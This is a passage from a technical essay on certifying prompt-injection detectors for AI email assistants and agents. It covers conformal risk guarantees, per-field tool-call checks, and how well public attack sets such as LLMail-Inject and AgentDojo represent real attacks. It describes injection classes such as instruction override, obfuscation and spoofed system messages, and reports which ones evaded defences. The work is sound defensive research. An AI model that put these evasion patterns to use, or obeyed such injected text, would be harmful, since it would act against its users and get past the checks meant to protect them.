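and the theorem states that the expected loss on the next example, $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]$, is at most $\alpha$. For a detector, a more cautious setting is a lower threshold, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $B=1$. The theorem also needs a strictest setting whose loss is within the limit, which blocking everything provides.

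The proof uses symmetry. Someone who saw the scores of all 1,000 attacks (the 999 calibration attacks and the next one), without knowing which was the next one, could pick the highest threshold that misses at most 50 of them. If the next attack is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, this threshold misses it with probability at most 5 per cent. The developer can't see the next attack's score, so assumes it will be missed and allows only 49 misses among the other 999. The developer's threshold is therefore never higher than the hypothetical one, and it blocks every attack that the hypothetical one would block.

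That last step requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases it. A loss that counts only missed attacks is monotone, but one that also counts blocked mail is not, because it can fall and then rise again as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever limit the developer chose.

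The symmetry comes from exchangeability, which means that the calibration attacks and the next attack have the same joint distribution in any order. This is weaker than independence. For example, emails drawn at random from a finite archive without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw changes what is left. The symmetry depends on the closed-world assumption because an attack from a different distribution is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, derive a bound without exchangeability by adding a term to $\alpha$. The term measures how much the joint distribution changes when the next example swaps places with a calibration example, and its true value is usually unknown.

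### What the 5 per cent is an average of

The theorem gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that its expected loss is an average over both future attacks and calibration sets. But the company draws only one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the attacks are independent and no two scores are equal, the missed-attack rate of the chosen threshold follows a Beta distribution. For 999 calibration attacks and a 5 per cent limit, this is Beta(50, 950), which has a mean of 5 per cent. About 48 per cent of companies following the rule would miss more than 5 per cent of attacks, and one in 20 would miss more than about 6.2 per cent. With only 19 calibration attacks, the mean is still 5 per cent, but about one company in seven would miss more than 10 per cent.

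A company that tells its customers "our detector misses at most 5 per cent of attacks" is making a claim about its own threshold, so it needs a guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration set it drew. It can get one by accepting a threshold only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate at that threshold is at most 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, this allows 38 misses in 999 calibration attacks, compared with 49 under a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 attacks to 59.

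This check needs no Bonferroni correction, even if the developer compares hundreds of thresholds. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so picking the highest one that passes amounts to testing them in order from the most cautious upwards. *Learn then Test* allows each test in such a sequence to use the full failure level.

The choice between the two guarantees makes only a modest difference with 999 attacks but a large one with a few dozen, and it is hard to interpret a certificate without knowing which kind of guarantee it provides.

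### Which part of a tool call went wrong?

Each of an agent's tool calls has several arguments, or fields. To send an email, for example, an agent fills in a recipient, a subject and a body. Text from an incoming message may legitimately influence the body of a reply, but it should not determine the recipient.

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore certify fields instead of whole calls. A field is violated if untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent. Every field has a role, such as target (a recipient or payment account), credential, command or content. For each role $r$, Rahman and colleagues want to limit $V(r)$, the share of all fields in that role that are violated but still allowed by the defence.

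A single limit on the violation rate across all fields can hide a high rate in a rare role. If $p_r$ is the share of fields with role $r$ and $V(r)$ is the violation rate for that role, the overall rate is $\sum_r p_r V(r)$, and keeping it below $\alpha$ guarantees only that $V(r)\le\alpha/p_r$. Targets made up about 12 per cent of fields in the data. Out of 1,000 fields, 10 violations would meet a 1 per cent limit, but if all 10 were among the 120 targets, the rate for targets would be 8.3 per cent. On the InjecAgent benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, a single limit of 10 per cent produced an overall violation rate of 2.9 per cent but let through every attacked target field.

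The proposed remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each role, with its own limit and threshold. A field's score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score is above the threshold, the defence stops the field and can either reject the call or restore a trusted value.

The tests used recorded runs of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, none of them recent. The table gives averages over the six models, in per cent. The fixed threshold imitates PACT, an earlier defence that tracks where each tool-call argument came from.

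| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, calls rejected | Tasks completed, values restored | Benign fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Conformal, all fields pooled | 6.0 | 27.4 | 35.0 | 16.4 |
| Fixed threshold per argument, no certificate | 2.1 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 6.6 |
| Conformal, separate for each role | 0.0 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 30.6 |

The pooled method had a 10 per cent limit here and the role-based method had a 1 per cent limit for targets, so the comparison favours the role-based method on security. But when Rahman and colleagues calibrated several kinds of single threshold to a 1 per cent limit, each either exceeded it for targets, by as much as 20 percentage points, or reduced task completion to 0.4 per cent on one model. Separate thresholds kept target violations between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent. However, the uncertified threshold, which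 let through 2.1 per cent of attacks, completed almost three times as many tasks as the separate thresholds when the defence rejected flagged calls.

Rare roles are also hard to certify separately. No model had more than 22 credential fields for calibration. With $n$ calibration fields, the smallest limit the rule can certify is $1/(n+1)$, which averaged 6.7 per cent for the model with the most data. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the group at 1 per cent. Pooling brings back the averaging problem on a smaller scale, and they acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover credentials alone.

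The rate $V(r)$ also depends on how common attacks are, because its denominator includes benign fields. In Rahman and colleagues' AgentDojo data, attackers had targeted 85 to 94 per cent of the target fields. In a real inbox the figure might be 1 per cent, and a defence could then meet a 1 per cent limit while stopping nothing. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this problem by calibrating on attacked fields alone. I expect most buyers of an email assistant would want this version.

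The recorded runs leave out what an agent does after the defence stops a call. Ray reran an agent with and without a gate on 389 matched tasks. With a strict gate, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call changes which calls the agent proposes next. The calls that reach a working gate may therefore not be exchangeable with calls recorded without one, even if no attacker has reacted to the defence.

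### Several fields from one attack

The role-based rule counts fields, but each run of the agent, or episode, can produce many fields. Suppose a poisoned newsletter tells the assistant to forward the contact list to 19 addresses. That episode supplies 19 recipient fields, and their scores may be almost identical. If these were the whole calibration set, the developer would set a threshold that stops all 19 and claim a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. But 19 almost identical scores from one episode are effectively a single score. The next episode is as likely to look less suspicious as more suspicious, so the chance of a miss is about 50 per cent.

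Rahman and colleagues write that field-level exchangeability holds when fields of the same role come from independent and identically distributed episodes. The newsletter example shows that this condition is not enough if one episode can supply several fields. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes the same failure in medical databases with several observations per patient. Rahman and colleagues do warn that correlated fields can make a sample look larger than it is, and that their high-probability certificate, which uses Clopper–Pearson bounds, is exact only for independent fields.

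Dependence is usually milder than in the newsletter example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard approximation for the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of examples in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 300 fields in groups of 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100. A test with no misses would then support an upper bound of roughly 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Kaur warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count, and recommends a model that lets the failure rate vary between groups.

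A developer can also calibrate on episodes directly. One way is to keep a single random field from each episode. This restores exchangeability, but *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) points out that it discards much of the data and makes the result more variable. The other way is to count an episode as a miss if any violated field gets through. This seems closer to what a user cares about, since one stolen contact list is enough to harm them.

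Calibrating on whole episodes can also need less data than calibrating on single calls. Ray shows that a developer can keep the risk for an episode of $H$ calls below $\delta$ by limiting the miss rate for each call to $\delta/H$. For 10 calls and a 5 per cent risk, the limit is 0.5 per cent per call, which requires at least 199 calibration violations. Calibrating on whole episodes requires only 19.

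Dependence within episodes probably has little effect on the results for tool calls. Each episode had at most one attacked field per role, and at least 85 per cent of target fields were attacked, so there were nearly as many episodes as target fields. Dependence between episodes worries me more. Ray's AgentDojo runs used 35 injection goals in 949 episodes, so an average of 27 episodes shared each goal. If Rahman and colleagues' data have a similar structure, and attacks with the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, their 145 to 531 calibration targets per model contain far less information than the same number of independent targets would. With 35 independent examples, the rule could not certify any limit below 2.8 per cent.

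### Allow, block or send for review

A system can send doubtful emails to a slower reviewer, either a person or a larger model, instead of allowing or blocking them itself. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 47,611 examples, of which 41,981 were attacks. A fast detector estimated the probability that each input was an attack. The system allowed inputs with low probabilities, blocked those with high ones and deferred the rest to GPT-5.5. The detectors were Jev, a commercial model trained to produce probabilities that software can act on, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

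Deferring uncertain inputs to a reviewer helps if the attacks that a detector would miss receive middling probabilities, but many did not. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no reviewer, Jev missed 65 per cent of attacks and both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90 per cent. The larger Prompt Guard gave its missed attacks an average probability of about 1 per cent. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw output by a constant fitted on calibration data, raised this to 29 per cent, but the same attacks stayed below 0.5. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the same inputs went to review first. It would make no difference to a conformal threshold either, because that depends only on the order.

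Lan and colleagues had to send about 92 per cent of inputs to the reviewer to cut the whole system's missed-attack rate to 1 per cent. At that rate, the system blocked 41 to 46 per cent of benign inputs. They used the test labels to find these settings, so the figures describe only this test and the thresholds are not certified.

The reviewer's own mistakes limit what deferral can achieve. An attack gets through if the detector allows it, or if the detector defers it and the reviewer lets it pass:

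$$R=\Pr(\text{allow}\mid\text{attack})+\Pr(\text{defer, then pass}\mid\text{attack}).$$

If the detector defers everything, $R$ is the reviewer's missed-attack rate. Lan and colleagues chose a very cautious setting for their reviewer, GPT-5.5, which then missed no attacks in a calibration sample but blocked 98.6 per cent of the benign inputs. Sending an email to that reviewer is little better than blocking it, and the review takes about four seconds.

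The 92 per cent figure doesn't predict the workload for a real inbox, because 88 per cent of the test inputs were attacks. But a reviewer would still have some benign inputs to check. The detector that deferred least handled only about 3,860 inputs by itself. Even if all of these were benign, the reviewer still saw 31 per cent of the 5,630 benign inputs.

Frequent abstention can also make a certificate look better than it is. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) concerns a system that either labels a security alert with an attack technique or abstains. Its conformal bound limits wrong labels as a share of all attack alerts, and the paper notes that this does not directly limit the error rate among labelled alerts. If a system abstains on 90 per cent of attack alerts and mislabels half of the rest, its wrong labels amount to only 5 per cent of all attack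 alerts.

A developer could apply conformal risk control to the detector and reviewer together, counting an attack as missed if it gets past both, but a fallible reviewer can break the monotonicity condition. If the developer sends more high-scoring emails to review, some attacks that the detector would have blocked may get through. The developer can avoid this by fixing the cut-off for blocking and lowering only the cut-off for allowing. Attacks then move only from "allowed" to "reviewed", which can't add misses as long as the reviewer's verdict on each email stays the same. If the reviewer still passes too many attacks when the detector allows nothing by itself, the developer can certify only the setting that blocks everything.

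## Do public attack sets represent real attacks?

A bound from 300 test attacks applies to the email assistant's customers only if those attacks resemble the ones in their inboxes. The safest way to get such a sample would be to draw at random from a record of attacks on similar assistants. A company launching a new product has no such record, so it will probably download a public attack set. Researchers and game designers made these sets for other purposes, such as comparing models or running a competition.

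### How people make attack sets

Researchers often build attack sets by inserting many requests into a few templates. A template is the wording around the attacker's request. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people construct injections, describes an extreme case in Agent Security Bench (ASB), which combines 400 requests with five templates to produce 2,000 attacks. A detector that has learned to recognise the five templates could block all 2,000 attacks and still miss one that uses a different template.

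Games and competitions get many people to invent attacks. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, players tried to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. In Tensor Trust, an online game whose attacks researchers published in 2024, players wrote prompts to guard their own accounts and tried to break into other players' accounts. Attacks collected this way vary far more than templated ones, but most of them fail. Across two later competitions, Damianakis and Psounis count about 2 per cent of distinct submissions as successful.

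A common and fair objection to game data is that players and criminals want different things. A player wins by getting the model to print the phrase, no matter who notices, whereas a thief needs the assistant to send the right data to the right address, preferably while finishing the user's task so that the user suspects nothing. Even so, the wording of an attack can carry over to other goals. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) tested this with attacks from a competition against a simulated email assistant. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time in the original setting and 37 per cent in a coding agent that could also send email. When a language model rewrote successful attacks for new goals, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time at uploading a file and 45 per cent at deleting calendar entries.

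Rewriting is also an easy way to enlarge a set, but paraphrases keep the same mix of attacks as the originals. Ten paraphrases of every attack make a set ten times larger with the same gaps. Asking a model to write new attacks using known techniques gives more variety, but many of them may not work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 attacks from a list of 12 families of techniques. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

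Some sets collect prompts that people have posted on forums. These are mostly jailbreaks, which typically make the model play a role or enter a fictional scenario, according to *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026). People tend to share prompts that are clever or funny, so a forum collection probably has too many of these and too few dull instructions hidden in invoices. Injections collected from live web pages or real résumés would be better evidence of what an assistant will meet, but they are rare and therefore hard to find. One scan cited by Damianakis and Psounis covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found just over 12,000 injections.

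### LLMail-Inject

The competition behind LLMail-Inject resembles the email assistant in this example. Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user, trying to make the user's assistant send a specified message to a specified address without the user asking for it. At the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails. At the third, the assistant searched the mailbox for a topic, so the attacker's email also had to turn up in the search. At the fourth, the attacker had to get the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into the message it sent.

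Participants faced four defences, separately and all together:

- *Spotlighting* marks the text of the emails so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.
- *Prompt Shield* is a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production.
- *TaskTracker* looks at the model's internal activations for signs that the emails have changed its task.
- An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the emails and flags injections.

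The organisers told participants how the defences worked and which one they were attacking. Participants could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which steps of the attack had succeeded, and they were not penalised for failed attempts.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, which drew another 90,916. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which Abdelnabi and colleagues count 208,095 as unique. Damianakis and Psounis count 148,514 distinct attacks from the same competition, probably because they used a different release of the data or different rules for merging duplicates.

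Fewer than 1 per cent of first-phase submissions got through every step. Evading the defence seems to have made attacks weaker. The assistant called the email tool for about 19 per cent of the submissions that a defence detected, but for only 4 per cent of those that went undetected. A detector's missed-attack rate on all the submissions would therefore be a poor measure of harm, because most of the attacks it missed would have failed anyway.

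The developer can choose a more potent subset instead. About 29,000 unique prompts triggered the email tool, and about 3,000 of these also evaded the defences. The smaller group is useful for stress tests, but it consists of attacks that particular defences missed, so it would be a strange sample for estimating any detector's average. Choosing a subset means choosing the source distribution $Q$.

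Even the full collection is narrow in some respects. All the participants pursued nearly the same goal, against either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, and cash prizes drew them towards the harder levels. Real attackers rarely get free attempts with feedback on each one, so the collection probably contains a larger share of attacks refined over hundreds of attempts than ordinary spam does.

### Six ways to build an injection

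To compare such different sources, Damianakis and Psounis developed PIAtlas, a taxonomy based on how an attacker constructs the injected text. It leaves out what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model and how the attacker found the wording. Each class changes one thing that may affect whether the model complies:

- *Instruction manipulation* changes the command itself, for example by telling the model to disregard earlier instructions.
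- *Structural spoofing* imitates a trusted format, such as a system message or a tool result.
- *Obfuscation* encodes, translates or rewords the command so that filters may not recognise it.
- *Social engineering* gives the model a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
- *Scenario framing* puts the request inside a role, a game or a fictional world.
- *Output coercion* dictates the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

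An attack can belong to several classes, and most do. The median template in the benchmarks uses two.

Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets and labelled 8,663 templates from them. They call the 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks the curated set. The other 4,000 were a random sample from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, which represents attackers who adapt to a defence. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. One of the two authors then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and no second person checked those labels. The human and model labels agreed on 97.7 per cent of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, but they gave exactly the same list of finer techniques for only 56 per cent of templates. The figures for classes are therefore much more reliable than those for single techniques.

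The table shows the percentage of templates in each class for some of the sources. Open-Prompt-Injection is the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, BrowseSafe tests browser agents, and CyberSecEval is a general security suite. A source covers a class if at least 5 per cent of its templates belong to that class.

| Source | Templates | Instruction | Structure | Obfuscation | Social | Scenario | Output | Classes covered |
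|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PIArena | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 5 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
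| All curated | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

The agent benchmarks researchers commonly use to test defences cover only two to four classes of attack, and none has a template with scenario framing. A low attack success rate on InjecAgent therefore doesn't show whether a defence would stop an email that claims to be urgent or hides its command in a cipher.

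The last two rows support the paper's claim that adaptive attackers favour classes that curated sets neglect. Obfuscation is the clearest example, at 69 per cent in adaptive attacks and 5 per cent in curated sets. Correcting for labelling errors lowers obfuscation from 69 to 63 per cent, and social engineering in the LLMail-Inject sample from 67 to 59 per cent, but doesn't reverse the comparison for either class.

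Some of the other differences depend on the relative sizes of the benchmarks. ASB supplies 43 per cent of the curated templates and has almost nothing outside the first two classes. Without it, social engineering rises from 29 to about 52 per cent of the curated templates, and output coercion rises to about 15 per cent, slightly above its share in LLMail-Inject. Obfuscation reaches only about 9 per cent. AgentDojo alone has shares of structural spoofing and social engineering similar to those in LLMail-Inject, so the main gap between them is in obfuscation.

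The LLMail-Inject sample of adaptive attacks is biased too. It over-represents successful wording because it comes from a part of the data that includes every first-phase submission marked as having triggered the email tool. It also comes from a single competition, and Damianakis and Psounis say others should repeat the comparison on different adaptive data.

PIAtlas also classifies 13 publicly disclosed incidents involving real products. All 13 used instruction manipulation, but only one used obfuscation, or two if a documented variant counts. In many of them the delivery method was decisive, such as hiding text in a web page's code, which PIAtlas excludes by design. Thirteen cases are too few to settle anything, but obfuscation was much rarer in them than in a competition where two-thirds of the attacks used it.

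### Nine properties of an attack in context

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injection together with the user's task and the system that reads it. The same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. For example, if a document says to send a report to some address, an assistant should not obey if its user wants a summary, but should if the user told it to follow the document's instructions.

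Their taxonomy has nine yes-or-no dimensions. Five concern the injection and its delivery: whether the source is trusted, whether the attack is split across several inputs, whether the user can see it, whether a person could read it without decoding, and whether it takes effect only when a condition is met. The other four concern its intended effects: whether it changes the agent's memory or settings, whether it stays on the user's topic, whether it changes which actions the agent takes or only their content, and whether it allows the user's task to finish.

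Chang and colleagues applied this scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject. Most of the attacks were visible, readable, unconditional and contained in a single input, and did not change the agent's memory. The exceptions came mainly from benchmarks built to study one unusual property. The scheme has 36 pairs of dimensions, and each pair can combine in four ways, which makes 144 combinations. The nine benchmarks together missed 19 of these, including 15 of the 36 that pair two less common properties, such as a hidden attack that also changes the agent's memory.

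Both papers agree that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage and that most benchmarks contain little encoded or disguised text. Both ask researchers to report which kinds of attack they tested. Their schemes classify attacks by different features, so a set can be varied in one and narrow in the other. LLMail-Inject covers five of the six PIAtlas classes, but Chang and colleagues annotate its 208,095 prompts as four configurations, because the competition had four scenarios. Hiding text in a web page's code changes the visibility label in the nine-dimension scheme but not the PIAtlas class.

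A small experiment shows how much these gaps can matter. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a language model rewrite each one so that the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action. Against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks worked, but seven of the variants (17.5 per cent) did. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the success rate of the original attacks is about 7.2 per cent, well below the variants' rate. That bound applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the originals, and the variants come from a different one. Across four added defences, the variants' success rate ranged from 2.5 to 20 per cent, but the sample is too small to rank the defences with any confidence.

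### Coverage is not representativeness

Filling every gap in a taxonomy would not make an attack set representative. The closed-world model requires each kind of attack to be as common in the set as it is in real use, and neither taxonomy measures real-world frequency. Damianakis and Psounis say that their frequencies describe public datasets, not real-world prevalence.

Suppose the email detector misses 30 per cent of obfuscated attacks and 1 per cent of all others. If a share $w$ of attacks is obfuscated, the overall missed-attack rate is

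$$R = 0.30\,w + 0.01\,(1-w).$$

$R$ is about 2.6 per cent with the curated share of 5.4 per cent, about 21 per cent with the LLMail-Inject sample's share of 68.7 per cent, and about 3.2 per cent with a share of one incident in 13. All three calculations use the same detector and assume that it does equally well on obfuscated attacks from every source, which is optimistic.

A benchmark that represented all six classes equally would help find a detector's weak points, but its average would weight the classes as if attackers used each one equally often. Developers who use such a benchmark should report the missed-attack rate for each class and be wary of the overall average.

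### Duplicates and missing attacks

Public attack sets are highly repetitive. When Damianakis and Psounis merged their 20 datasets, nearly half of the records (423,876 of 868,374) were exact duplicates. One family of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Merging exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates, such as the same attack with a different name or an extra space. Damianakis and Psounis kept LLMail-Inject out of their curated set because its near-duplicates would have dominated the counts.

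If copies of an attack fall in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorising it. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting their data by team and phase to reduce this. Near-duplicates also make a sample look larger than it is. LLMail-Inject has about 208,000 unique prompts from 402 teams, or roughly 518 per team. If the correlation between outcomes within a team were only 0.1, these prompts would be equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size in Kaur's paper. The true correlation depends on the detector, but it is unlikely to be zero, because teams reused what had worked.

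Benchmarks also have recognisable styles. Damianakis and Psounis told a language model to attend to rhetorical strategy and used it to group the curated templates by similarity of wording. Two templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques were placed in the same group 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for random pairs. A detector could therefore learn one laboratory's writing style instead of the features that make a text an attack, and lose accuracy on a new dataset.

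Cleaning a public attack set can't add attacks that nobody published. Some attackers keep working methods to themselves, and a company that suffers an attack may not want to discuss it. Researchers also hold data back. Lakera, a security company, keeps more than 40 million submissions to its Gandalf game private. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that, of two other competitions on indirect injection, one did not release its dataset and the other released only part of what its organisers called the lower-quality attacks. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, but as a result public sets contain too few of the best ones.

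Disclosed incidents are a selected sample too. Security researchers found and published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as well as the best-known attacks on Slack AI and GitHub Copilot. Researchers look for flaws that are new and serious enough to report, so their reports may never include attacks that are unoriginal but profitable.

### Simple attacks and real system prompts

An attack set can also be unrepresentative because of the applications it targets. Cui and colleagues compared seven standard laboratory tasks with 30 system prompts that developers had written for custom versions of ChatGPT. They combined these 37 targets with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions, for a total of 143,745 queries. They ran the prompts directly on the models and attacked no live product, although they describe the targets as real-world applications.

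On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 32 per cent of the time against the developers' prompts and 12 per cent against the laboratory tasks. Attacks on Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini also succeeded more often against the developers' prompts. Cui and colleagues think this is because a real prompt is often open-ended, so the model can mistake the injected task for another request from the user. A laboratory prompt that asks only for a text's sentiment makes that mistake less likely. The choice of prompt affects the attack success rate, but not the missed-attack rate of a detector that reads only the incoming email.

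Simple attack instructions usually worked better than complex ones, with average success rates on Llama 3 of 40 and 25 per cent respectively. The five simple instructions came from Liu and colleagues, and the 16 complex ones mostly from Tensor Trust and a public dataset by the company Deepset. Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to resist elaborate prompts, while plain ones look like ordinary input. If they are right, attack sets that favour ingenious prompts will under-represent the simple ones that work.

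The heavy use of obfuscation in LLMail-Inject is compatible with Cui and colleagues' result, although it seems to point the other way. Most LLMail-Inject participants had to get past a detector and could revise their attacks when it caught them. Cui and colleagues used fixed instructions, and their main comparison had no added defence. Attackers may keep to plain text until something blocks it, in which case no single mix of simple and complex attacks is right for every application.

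Their test of one detector, InjecGuard, shows how much an average can depend on the choice of attacks. Overall, 19.3 per cent of attacks got past it. It stopped nearly all attacks that used most of the 21 instructions, but let through more than 70 per cent of those that used any of four others. Four out of 21 is 19 per cent, so the overall figure mostly reflects how many of the instructions InjecGuard usually missed. Without those four, InjecGuard would have looked almost perfect, however many queries the test set contained.

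### AgentDojo's warning

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) anticipated part of this problem in *AgentDojo*. They built four simulated workplaces, for office work, Slack, travel and banking, in which an agent calls tools to carry out a user's task. Some of the data it reads has slots for injections. The first version combined 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals into 629 test cases. They used ordinary code to check whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded, because an injection might also fool a language model acting as the judge.

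The AgentDojo paper says the benchmark was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", and gives two reasons. Most prompt injections at the time were generic, whereas benchmarks for other security problems can use attacks optimised against a particular defence. Even where strong optimised attacks exist, it is easy to build a fragile defence that stops any specific one, so a fair test has to adapt to the defence. Researchers can therefore add their own attacks to AgentDojo with a short function. They can also run several attacks on each case and count it as broken if any succeeds, which roughly approximates an attacker who picks the best method for each target.

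AgentDojo nevertheless came with a ready-made attack, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, and many later papers have used its built-in attacks as a fixed test. Dhouib and colleagues, for example, tested their training method this way. Damianakis and Psounis list AgentDojo among the benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences, but could extract only 46 distinct attack instructions from it. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, has an attack success rate below 5 per cent on AgentDojo but 32 per cent on attacks from their competition.

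Testing against a fixed attack is understandable because it makes results comparable across papers, whereas the result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of whoever runs it.

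## What happens when the attacks come from a different source?

The email assistant's developer can certify that its detector misses at most 1 per cent of attacks from the source distribution, $Q$. Suppose that 10 per cent of the attacks customers receive belong to a class absent from $Q$, such as instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and that the detector misses 60 per cent of these. The other 90 per cent come from $Q$. Nobody is reacting to the detector, because these attackers would have used calendar invitations anyway. The missed-attack rate in use could then be as high as

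$$R_P(d)=0.90\times 0.01+0.10\times 0.60=0.069,$$

or 6.9 per cent. The new class contributes 6 of those 6.9 percentage points. Even if a bigger test on the old source lowered the certified rate to 0.01 per cent, the rate in use could still be 6.0 per cent.

### Two bounds

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ adds up the extra probability of every attack that is more likely under $P$:

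$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big).$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no attack in common. It also limits how far the missed-attack rate can rise:

$$R_P(d)-R_Q(d)=\sum_x\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\,m_d(x)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Attacks that are less likely under $P$ can only lower the sum. Those that are more likely add at most their extra probability, reaching that maximum only if the detector misses them all. In the calendar example the distance is 0.10, so the bound is 1 + 10 = 11 per cent. The true figure is lower because the detector catches 40 per cent of the new class.

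A different bound holds if no attack is more than $M$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. Each missed attack is then at most $M$ times as common as before, so

$$R_P(d)\le M\,R_Q(d).$$

This bound works best when the same attacks appear in different proportions. In the earlier example, obfuscated attacks made up 5.4 per cent of the curated benchmarks and 68.7 per cent of the LLMail-Inject sample, and the missed-attack rate rose from about 2.6 to 21 per cent. $M$ is about 12.7, which gives a bound of 33 per cent, compared with 66 per cent from total variation. The ratio bound is useless for the calendar attacks because they have zero probability under $Q$, so no finite $M$ exists.

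To use either bound, the company has to know how far $P$ is from $Q$, and the 300 attacks from $Q$ contain no information about that. It would need a sample from $P$, which it could use to measure the missed-attack rate directly. Even a sample of 300 attacks from $P$ could miss some classes of attack. A class that makes up 1 per cent of deployed attacks has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing, and a class that makes up one in a million will almost certainly not appear, although it is enough to make $M$ infinite.

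Counting individual emails doesn't work either, because two samples from the same distribution may have no email in common. The developer has to group the emails into classes, but can only define classes for attacks that someone has already seen. For any other kind of attack, the developer has to assume both its share of attacks and how often the detector misses it.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

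A developer can get some idea of how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving a known source out of training and then testing on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets. They contained about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The prompts included indirect injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets and benign text.

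The detectors were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin first tested them by ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the data, trains on four-fifths and tests on the rest. Nearly every test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that the probe also saw in training. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset (after merging two nearly identical ones).

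The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

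With Llama, the probe ranked 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly under ordinary cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 on unseen datasets. Part of this increase may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, since those scores may not be comparable. Results for single datasets avoid that problem, and some are worse than the pooled result.

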